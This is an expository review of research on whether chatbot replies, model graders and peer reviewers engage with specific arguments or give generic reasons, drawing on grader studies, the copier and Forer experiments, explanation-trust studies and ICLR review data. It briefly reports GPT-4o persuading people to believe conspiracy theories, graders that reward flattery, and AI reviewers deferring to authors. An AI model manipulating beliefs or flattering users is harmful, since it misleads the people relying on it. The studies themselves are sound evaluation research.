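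The committee members admitted that the judgments had seemed sound to them too until they read closely. GPT-4.1's judgment addressed a legal problem that wasn't in the case, much like a reply that answers an argument the user never made. The study used only three texts and a grader released in 2024, so it can't show how accurate current graders are, but it does show that detailed criteria and a model answer aren't enough to make a grader check the substance.

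### Agreement between graders

A common remedy is to use several model graders and trust them when they agree. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) examined this in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, using data from a competition for debating systems. Six models graded replies on the philosopher Paul Grice's four conversational maxims: amount of information, truth and support, relevance, and clarity. The organisers' own annotators judged the same qualities.

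In one debate, the user argued that photographs from space prove the Earth is round. The system was supposed to argue against the user, but it replied that although some people doubt photographs, other evidence shows that the Earth is round. The annotators failed the reply on all four maxims because it took the user's side. All six models passed it on all four, so checking whether they agreed would not have revealed this obvious fault. A score sheet for each argument might also have passed the reply, because it does engage with the point about photographs.

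Because 78% of the replies were relevant, a grader that always answered "yes" had an F1 score of 0.87 on relevance. The six models scored only slightly higher, at 0.88 to 0.90. On truth and support, always answering "yes" scored 0.38, and the models scored only 0.21 to 0.29. These low scores are partly due to the maxims, since "quality" can cover accuracy, evidence or sound reasoning. Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend scoring these separately.

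Grading models from the same company agreed especially closely. The average correlation was 0.844 between the scores of two Claude models and 0.772 between those of two GPT models. Models from the same family probably share many tendencies, so adding a second one as a grader provides little independent evidence. Miyaguchi and Johnston tried to correct for this statistically, but it helped only a little.

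People also disagree about relevance. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge whether replies to questions from Reddit addressed the question without drifting to another topic. Two people checked its labels for 150 replies. One considered 51% of the labels correct and the other 73%. A larger model would probably do better, but the 22-point gap between the two people suggests that the criterion itself was unclear.

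In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, by contrast, the graders almost never disagreed about relevance. But nearly every defence was relevant, and both graders were models, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would have judged relevance the same way.

### Testing the grader before using it

Clearer instructions help models compare explanations. Byun and colleagues paired biological explanations with almost identical copies in which they had replaced the initial cause, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the two described the same mechanism. It detected the difference in 38% of pairs with no rubric, 83% with a general rubric, and 96% with a rubric that made it assess the cause, the route and the outcome separately. None of these prompts led it to label a rewording as a real difference.

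This supports having a grader fill in the sheet one argument at a time instead of asking whether the reply is responsive overall. But even the most detailed rubric caught only 21% of changes to a middle step, and swapping the order of the two explanations changed 5.6% of the decisions under each rubric. A faulty step in the middle of an answer to the user's argument may be similarly easy to miss.

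An evaluator can test a grader in the same way, by making small changes to a reply whose correct scores are known. In the reply that answers the employee's arguments, deleting the sentence about the budget should change only the score in the budget row. Changing the reply to say that the manager approved the claim should change the fairness score, even though the text looks almost the same. Adding a compliment about how carefully the employee has thought about the decision should not change any score, and a grader that raises its scores is rewarding politeness.

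## Whether human readers notice generic reasons

Rubrics and graders take work to set up, while a chatbot's users already read its replies and can quickly say whether they were satisfied. If users reliably rated generic justifications lower, their ratings could replace most of the tests described so far.

A rating can reflect at least three things: whether the user noticed that the reply ignored an argument, whether the user felt heard, and whether the reply changed the user's mind. These don't have to go together. For example, the listing reply might make the employee feel heard and persuade them to report the colleague, without the employee noticing that it never explains why the approved budget makes no difference.

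### An empty reason at the copier

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from an experiment in a New York university library, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first, giving either no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

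| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with empty reason | Agreed with real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The researchers had predicted this pattern. They argued that people asked for a small favour agree out of habit when they hear any reason, and consider its content only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

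Popular accounts often leave out the large favours and conclude that any reason works as well as a good one. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) shows that the data give this conclusion little support. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. This effect was 33 points larger for small favours than for large ones, but the standard error of that difference is 19, so the claim that size matters is also weakly supported. For large favours, even the advantage of a real reason over the other two requests was not statistically significant.

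*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984), a partial replication, found that people at copiers did pay attention to the reason. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two other studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result, although Folkes had changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the popular one.

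The experiment also measured only what people did, and someone who lets a stranger copy five pages may well notice that the reason is silly but not care.

### One personality sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) asked people how well a text fitted them. He gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests, and a week later handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

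The students rated how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, and the average was about 4.3. They then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. Only two students accepted all 13 statements, so at least fourteen of those who gave the sketch a 5 did not accept everything in it. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of separate statements.

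Forer then read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar in their sketch. Every hand went up and the class burst out laughing. The statement was as true as before, but the students now knew that everyone had received it. Chatbot users rarely learn this, because they see only the replies to their own messages.

The students weren't entirely wrong, however, because Forer asked whether the sketch described them, and most of it did. He didn't ask whether it would describe their classmates equally well. He also had no group that received individual sketches, so we can't tell from the experiment whether students would have rated those higher.

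Readers may also judge a text more favourably when it flatters them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that when people received fictitious AI predictions about themselves, they found positive ones more valid, personalised, reliable and useful. A stock reply that tells the employee to say nothing, as the employee hoped, might therefore seem more personal than a careful reply that recommends reporting.

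### Empty explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, repeated the copier comparison with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although salad was her least favorite food.

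One group saw no explanations. A second group saw empty explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third group was told that the app used these details to calculate calorie needs and body mass index, and saw how certain each recommendation was. The table gives the number of people out of ten in each group.

| Response | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
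|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after empty explanations than after real ones. The choice of salad is more relevant to generic justification, because the app never addressed the mother's dislike of salad. All ten people without explanations respected her dislike. Four of those with empty explanations disregarded it, saying they wanted the best result for her.

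With ten people per group, a difference of four to none could be chance, and the study is far too small to show that empty and real explanations work equally well. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the app after real explanations, compared with three after empty ones. The difference in trust between empty explanations and no explanation is less likely to be chance.

Poor explanations can also make people trust a system less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who received bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who received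 none. These results may differ from those for the diet app because people in both experiments could judge the picture or song for themselves, while the app's users had little to check its claims against.

### Satisfied users who learned nothing

Satisfaction can stay the same even when an empty explanation leaves people worse informed. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age for retirees to start claiming a US state pension. After each attempt, a third saw only the right answer. Another third also read an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run." The rest read a useful explanation, such as that this retiree would live long and should wait for larger monthly payments.

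When tested without help, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. Yet readers of both kinds of explanation were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which used chess puzzles, people learned more from "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" than from "This move is the most advantageous".

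The survey questions partly explain the equal satisfaction. Two of the three statements behind the satisfaction score were about enjoying the agent or working with it. The researchers also asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios, and those answers correlated with test errors at −0.32, compared with −0.07 for satisfaction. People who felt they were doing well may have credited the explanations, so this doesn't prove that they recognised good ones. But it suggests that "Did this help you understand?" is a better question than "Were you satisfied?"

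### Explanations written by language models

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves in the pension and chess studies. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used text from DeepSeek's models instead. In this study, 125 people saw answers to exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problem. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

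| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

People who saw an argument for the answer were more willing to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%). Each figure in the table is based on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so gaps of five or six points could be due to chance.

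These explanations addressed the particular problem, so specific reasons, like stock ones, can mislead people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations made people rely more on models' answers, including wrong ones. People relied on the answers less when they noticed inconsistencies in an explanation.

Letting people compare replies may help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Palod and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Sharma and others, report that users who saw explanations in isolation trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people saw pairs of responses in which one was objectively better, but their trust didn't always follow quality.

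Evaluators can't avoid the problem by using models instead of human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge energy forecasts with and without written explanations. The explanations didn't make the judges more accurate on any of five tasks. A control with empty text indicated that the presence of text, rather than its content, made the judges more confident.

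The evidence on feeling heard is more indirect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked repeatedly with a model about relationships. They rated two personalised versions 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations more personalised than an ordinary one, so users can sense whether a model knows things about them. But the listing reply also shows knowledge of the user, and the templated replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied seemed more empathic to readers than human ones, so feeling heard probably depends more on recognition than on getting an answer.

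### Answering the evidence a person gives

If stock reasons satisfy people, they might also persuade them. The main evidence on tailored argument comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked believers to describe a theory and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over several turns. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The main result, based on 2,044 people, held after the researchers corrected their data in September 2026.

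The control group talked to the model about something unrelated, so the experiment shows that the conversations worked, but not that they worked because the model answered each person's own evidence. A good general rebuttal might have worked as well, especially if most believers in a theory cite the same few facts.

*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The effect survived when the model was concise, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when people knew it was meant to change their minds. It disappeared only when the model had to persuade without counterevidence. The researchers conclude that targeted counterarguments cause the effect. The result is strong evidence that facts matter, but weaker evidence that they have to address the person's own reasons.

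*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* comes closer to comparing tailored with general material. Days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 789 Americans either discussed their suspicions with a model, talked to one about an unrelated topic, or read a fact sheet about the attack. The discussions reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two groups. But a five-turn conversation differs from a fact sheet in length and effort as well as in tailoring. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would need to give some people a conversation of the same length that answers another believer's evidence.

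Even if tailored replies were clearly more persuasive, persuasion wouldn't be a test of good reasons. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 2,724 people who were unsure about them. The model could persuade people to believe the theories as well as to doubt them. Readers can be persuaded by a skilful bad answer as well as a good one, and they can also reject a good one.

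### Failing to notice a dodge

Politicians often answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked. Rogers and Norton found in four studies (*The Artful Dodger*) that listeners can miss this when the two questions are similar. They suggest that listeners are usually forming an impression of the speaker instead of checking whether the speaker answers the question. Listeners preferred a fluent answer to a similar question over a halting answer to the question asked.

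Language models are almost always fluent, so this result is discouraging for user ratings. A reply that treats the approved budget as an approved claim is the kind of near miss that listeners overlook. But Rogers and Norton also found that listeners caught more dodges when the question stayed visible during the answer, and rated dodgers lower when the researchers had told them to look for dodges.

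Chatbot users have some advantages over those listeners. They wrote the arguments themselves, and they can scroll back and reread both their arguments and the chatbot's reply, though they may not do so unless prompted.

### When a rating says something about engagement

An overall satisfaction score is weak evidence that a reply engaged with the user's arguments, particularly if the user saw only that reply, liked its verdict and had little reason to study it. Forer's generic sketch averaged 4.3 out of 5, so a high average means little until the evaluator knows what a stock reply would have scored. Eiband and colleagues recommend empty explanations as a baseline, and the same baseline works for chatbots. The evaluator can show some volunteers a stock reply and others one that answers the user's arguments. If both get similar ratings, the rating question isn't measuring engagement.

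High stakes should make readers more careful, but the copier experiment is only weak evidence for this. Motivation also isn't enough when readers can't check the content. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study were paid to be accurate and still accepted 58% of the wrong answers that came with a supporting argument. The employee can more easily spot an omission because they know what they wrote, but they may not know whether a reason about accounting rules is sound.

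Ratings become much more informative when the reader has to check each argument. An evaluator could keep the employee's message on screen, list its three points, and ask the employee to copy, for each point, the sentence that explains why it does or doesn't change the advice. In the listing reply, the employee would find only their own points to copy. The ratings would still be somewhat noisy, since even Demszky and colleagues' trained raters agreed only moderately about uptake. The experiments on dodged questions and personality sketches support this approach, although neither involved people judging replies to their own arguments.

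Specific complaints, such as "It never said why losing a job doesn't matter," are also worth collecting because anyone can check them against the reply. A thumbs-down alone is harder to interpret, since the user may simply have disliked being told to report a colleague.

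## Field evidence from peer review

In peer review, people give reasons in earnest because a paper's publication depends on them. When researchers submit a paper to a journal or conference, a few others in the field review it, each giving a recommendation and the reasons for it. The authors can often answer in a rebuttal, and the reviewers can then reply or change their scores.

Peer review is a good place to look for generic reasons because each review should respond to one particular paper, so anyone can check its reasons against a known text. Many reviews are also public. The machine learning conference ICLR, for example, publishes its reviews, rebuttals and discussions even for papers it rejects.

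Peer review is an imperfect match for a chatbot conversation because a good reviewer often raises problems the authors never discussed, so there may be no argument to answer. A reviewer's reply to a rebuttal is a closer match, because by then the authors have argued against particular criticisms.

### A trial of feedback on vague comments

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that authors at a 2023 computational linguistics conference flagged 12.9% of the reviews they received as poor, mainly for vague, surface-level criticism. The researchers ran a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025 to test whether a model could reduce such criticism.

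Before reviewing began, the papers were split into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. About an hour after a selected reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 sent private comments on three kinds of fault: vague or generic criticisms, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Nearly all the feedback was about vagueness. The system rarely commented that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper, because it could do so only if it quoted the passage the reviewer had missed.

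The conference received 44,831 reviews on 11,553 papers. The researchers selected 22,467 of these reviews, and 18,946 received feedback.

| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received feedback |
| Average words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' rebuttals | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' replies | 110 words | 116 words |
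| Reviewers who changed a score after the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% figure (5,031 reviews) excludes selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the system classified them as good enough already. The control group still includes such reviews, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But even if none of the excluded reviews were revised, 22.4% of all selected reviews changed, more than twice the control rate, so the feedback clearly caused revisions.

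There is less evidence that the revisions made reviews more specific. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Across the whole experiment, reviewers adopted fewer than one in five of the 69,836 suggestions, according to a model's estimate.

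Adopting a suggestion could also mean very different things, as three published examples show. One reviewer had complained that several theorems needed a strong assumption. After the feedback, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that had gone beyond it and explained what the authors could add. Another reviewer left a complaint about missing visual tasks unchanged and pasted the system's two suggested questions underneath. A third had asked how the method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. After being told that the paper already included results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

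All three reviewers made their comments more specific, but only the first gave a better reason. The third may have had a legitimate new question, but didn't acknowledge in the revised comment that the paper had answered the old one.

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals and replies as a sign of greater engagement. The feedback was randomly assigned, so it did cause the extra length, but longer reviews also give authors more to respond to. The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant, and it would be a poor measure of specificity anyway, because clearer comments can strengthen the case against a paper as easily as the case for it.

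### When reviewers raise the same problems

If several reviewers relied on the same stock criticisms, their reviews of a paper would repeat each other. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured such repetition in conference and journal reviews. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, first read each review separately and listed its criticisms, counting each problem that needed its own fix as one. The model then compared the lists for a paper and grouped criticisms that identified the same problem in the same part of it. For two reviews that raise the sets of problems A and B,

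overlap = number of problems in both A and B / number of problems in the smaller set

If one review raises five problems and another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in November 2026. Reviewers raised about as many problems as before, but a third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12.

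Gusev also ran the reviews through MELD, a program that detects machine-written text, and grouped pairs of reviews by whether MELD flagged neither, one or both.

| Reviews flagged in the pair | Overlap in 2026 | Overlap in 2027 | Share of pairs in 2026 | Share of pairs in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.8% | 14.5% | 32.1% | 15.1% |
| One | 11.9% | 17.9% | 46.6% | 44.6% |
| Both | 14.1% | 27.5% | 21.3% | 40.4% |

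In 2027, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped 13 points more than pairs of unflagged reviews. Some of that gap may come from the papers, since reviewers are more likely to agree about a paper with an obvious flaw. When Gusev compared flagged and unflagged pairs within the same paper, the gap for 2026 and 2027 combined was 4.5 points.

Repeated criticisms are not necessarily generic. If two reviewers both notice that the main experiment lacks a control group, their reviews overlap, although the criticism might fit few other papers. Generic reviews can also have no overlap, as when one reviewer writes "the novelty is limited" and another writes "the writing needs work".

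Generic criticisms should recur in reviews of different papers, and Gusev found little sign of that. In a sample used to validate the method, overlap was 11.1% between reviews of the same paper and 0.4% between reviews of different papers. In a separate check at ICLR, overlap between reviews of different papers was 0.2% in 2026 and 0.1% in 2027. Luna also marked each criticism that would fit most papers in the field. With those criticisms excluded, overlap at ICLR still rose by 9.4 points, so vague complaints can't explain the increase.

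However, the strict matching rule may have hidden some reusable criticisms. Luna had to keep the names of datasets and methods when listing criticisms, and to treat two missing comparisons as separate problems. The same request made about different datasets would therefore probably not match, as in Liang and colleagues' swap test. Requests for broader experiments, which a reviewer can easily reuse by changing the name of the dataset, also grew from 13% of ICLR criticisms in 2020–2022 to 18% in 2027, while complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10%.

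The link with machine writing is also hard to interpret. Overlap rose by 3.7 points even between unflagged reviews, compared with 9.3 points across all pairs. Gusev attributes the 5.6-point difference to pairs with flagged reviews, but describes this as an accounting exercise, not an estimate of what language models caused.

A flag doesn't show who thought of the criticism. MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and a reviewer who takes ideas from a chatbot but writes them up personally may not be flagged. The two detectors also gave very different results, with MELD flagging 62.7% of the 2027 reviews and GigaCheck flagging 16.8%. Similar phrasing explains little of the gap between flagged and unflagged pairs, since rewriting human reviews with a model raised their overlap by less than one point.

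An experiment could settle the question of cause if reviewers followed its rules. Gusev summarises a randomised trial at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, which banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and scores and decisions hardly differed. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, so the trial compares the two policies rather than reviews written with and without a model.

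### Machine-written reviews can be generic or specific

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) looked for stock phrases such as "well-written" and "significant contribution" in reviews of 31 papers. At least one appeared in 30 of the reviews by a Llama model but in only 3 of those by a GPT model. The phrases also appeared in 20 of 96 remarks by human reviewers. Knowing that a machine wrote a review is therefore little help in judging whether its praise is boilerplate.

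The GPT model's reviews of ICLR papers also contained an average of 113 references to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations, while human reviews contained between one and two. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written reviews, uses such references as one measure of engagement with a paper. Like shared words, these references show only that the reviewer mentioned something. A reviewer can cite a table and still misread it, or ask for a result that the next table contains.

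Expert readers can check for such mistakes. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each with quotations.

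On average, the scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper correct, significant and well supported. The figure was 48.2% for the human reviewer they rated highest on each paper and 36.2% for the one they rated lowest. Language models can therefore write substantive reviews, at least when they are instructed to give evidence.

The scientists also wrote 260 comments about specific weaknesses of the AI reviews. They called a review vague or long-winded in only 24 of these comments. They more often objected that the model didn't account for the norms of the field (54 comments) or wrongly listed something as missing from the paper (37).

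In an example of the first kind, from particle physics, GPT-5.2 quoted a paper's description of its statistical model in detail, then objected that the authors had not released enough information for outsiders to reproduce the result. The scientist considered the criticism irrelevant and replied that research teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep this material internal. GPT-5.2 had applied a general standard of open science and filled in the details from the paper, so a reader who looked only for specific details would not have recognised it as a stock objection.

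The second kind is closer to ignoring a user's argument. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a correction, with an equation. The criticism was about the right paper and the right problem, but it would have read the same if the paper had included no correction.

Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers repeated each other far more than people did. When they compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, about 21% of the pairs matched for two AI reviewers and about 3% for two people. These figures aren't comparable with Gusev's, because Gusev divides by the number of problems in the shorter review.

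The overlap percentages also exaggerate the contrast between AI and human reviewers, because the AI reviews were shorter. If each criticism can match only one in the other review, two reviews with four criticisms each produce 16 pairs, of which at most four (25%) can match. Two reviews with nine criticisms each, close to the human average, produce 81 pairs, of which at most nine (11%) can match. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers overlapped roughly three times as much as the human reviewers, not seven times. This difference is still large, and suggests that asking a second model for an independent opinion adds less than asking a second person.

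### Specific reviews that miss the error

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewing system built mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. The strengths and weaknesses in the system's reviews were sorted by the part of the submission each one concerned. The system made fewer general remarks about a submission as a whole than human reviewers did.

In 38 sessions, researchers uploaded their own papers to the system and rated the reviews it wrote. Every section of the review averaged at least 4 out of 5 for specificity. The researchers didn't rate human reviews on the same scale, so the scores can't show whether the system's reviews were more specific than human ones. They accepted only 68% of the weaknesses they responded to, compared with 92% of the strengths, although authors may well reject some valid criticisms.

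In the same paper, Teo and colleagues ran what amounts to an edit test. They took 257 published conference papers and changed one passage at a time so that it contradicted the rest, producing 1,164 altered versions. A reviewer who follows the argument should notice the contradiction. With four reviews per paper, the system caught over 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three older systems, though part of the improvement came from using a newer model. All the systems tended to miss contradictions in minor details more often than those in main claims.

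Real errors were harder to find. In papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, the system identified the stated mistake in 16% of cases, or 26% when the researchers also counted similar criticisms. Some withdrawal notices were too vague to match confidently with the system's criticisms, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, a review can cover a proof in detail and still miss the step that fails.

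*PeerCheck* (2026) suggests that readers can distinguish a review's specificity from its faithfulness. Annotators compared four reviews of each of 40 papers, one written by a person and three produced with language models. They most often chose a revised machine-written review as the most specific and the human review as the most faithful.

### Whether reviewers answer the authors

A reviewer who doesn't respond to a rebuttal is like a chatbot that ignores a user's argument. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) used more than 70,000 reviews to measure how often reviewers didn't respond to rebuttals.

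| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that authors responded to | 79.7% | 73.1% |
| Reviews whose reviewer joined the discussion | 39.6% | 50.5% |
| Scores that stayed the same | 81% | 75% |
| Reviewers who joined, if the score stayed the same | 30.7% | 39.1% |
| Reviewers who joined, if the score rose | 80.7% | 86.9% |

About half of the authors' responses in 2024 and 31% in 2025 got no written reply, even if we assume that every reviewer who joined the discussion was replying to an author. Some reviewers evidently read the rebuttal without replying, because 13% of those who raised their scores in 2025 wrote nothing in the discussion. A reviewer who wrote only "Thank you, I will keep my score" would still count as having joined, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers answered an argument.

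Kargaran and colleagues also had a model label the strategies in authors' rebuttals for a sample of 4,000 papers. Scores tended to rise after clarifications backed by evidence and to stay the same after vague defences. Reviewers may have been responding to good reasons, but the quality of the papers could also explain the pattern. Authors with weak papers may have only vague defences to offer, and those papers would probably have kept their low scores anyway. Bare agreement or disagreement, which gives no reason, was also associated with higher scores. The reviewer's original score and the other reviewers' scores predicted score changes better than any strategy did.

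Even before language models became common, reviewers often left their reviews unchanged after rebuttals. At NIPS 2016, a machine learning conference since renamed NeurIPS, only 1,193 of 12,154 reviews changed, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017). *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites a higher figure for ICML 2020, where 43% of reviewers updated their reviews. An unchanged review may be justified if the rebuttal was unconvincing.

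*Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites estimates that language models contributed more to reviews by people who engaged less with rebuttals, and to reviews submitted close to the deadline. Reviewers who are short of time may both rely on a model and skip the discussion, so using a model may not be what makes them less responsive.

*ReviewerToo* (2025) found that automated reviewers performed worse after reading rebuttals, and suggests that they defer too readily to authors. A programme committee that used such systems to replace reviewers who don't reply to rebuttals would get more replies, but the new reviewers might also give in to authors more often.

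Testing whether replies answer arguments would require checking each point separately. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this for authors' replies to reviewers. A model has to label each of the reviewer's concerns as resolved, partly resolved, not resolved or deflected, and identify the evidence the authors gave. Some authors replaced the experiment a reviewer wanted with a weaker one. In several cases the reviewer then said they were satisfied, but the model is instructed not to treat that as proof that the authors resolved the concern.

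The same labels would work for reviewers' replies to authors. They would distinguish reviewers who explained why the authors' defence failed from those who changed the subject, as the one who switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3 may have done.
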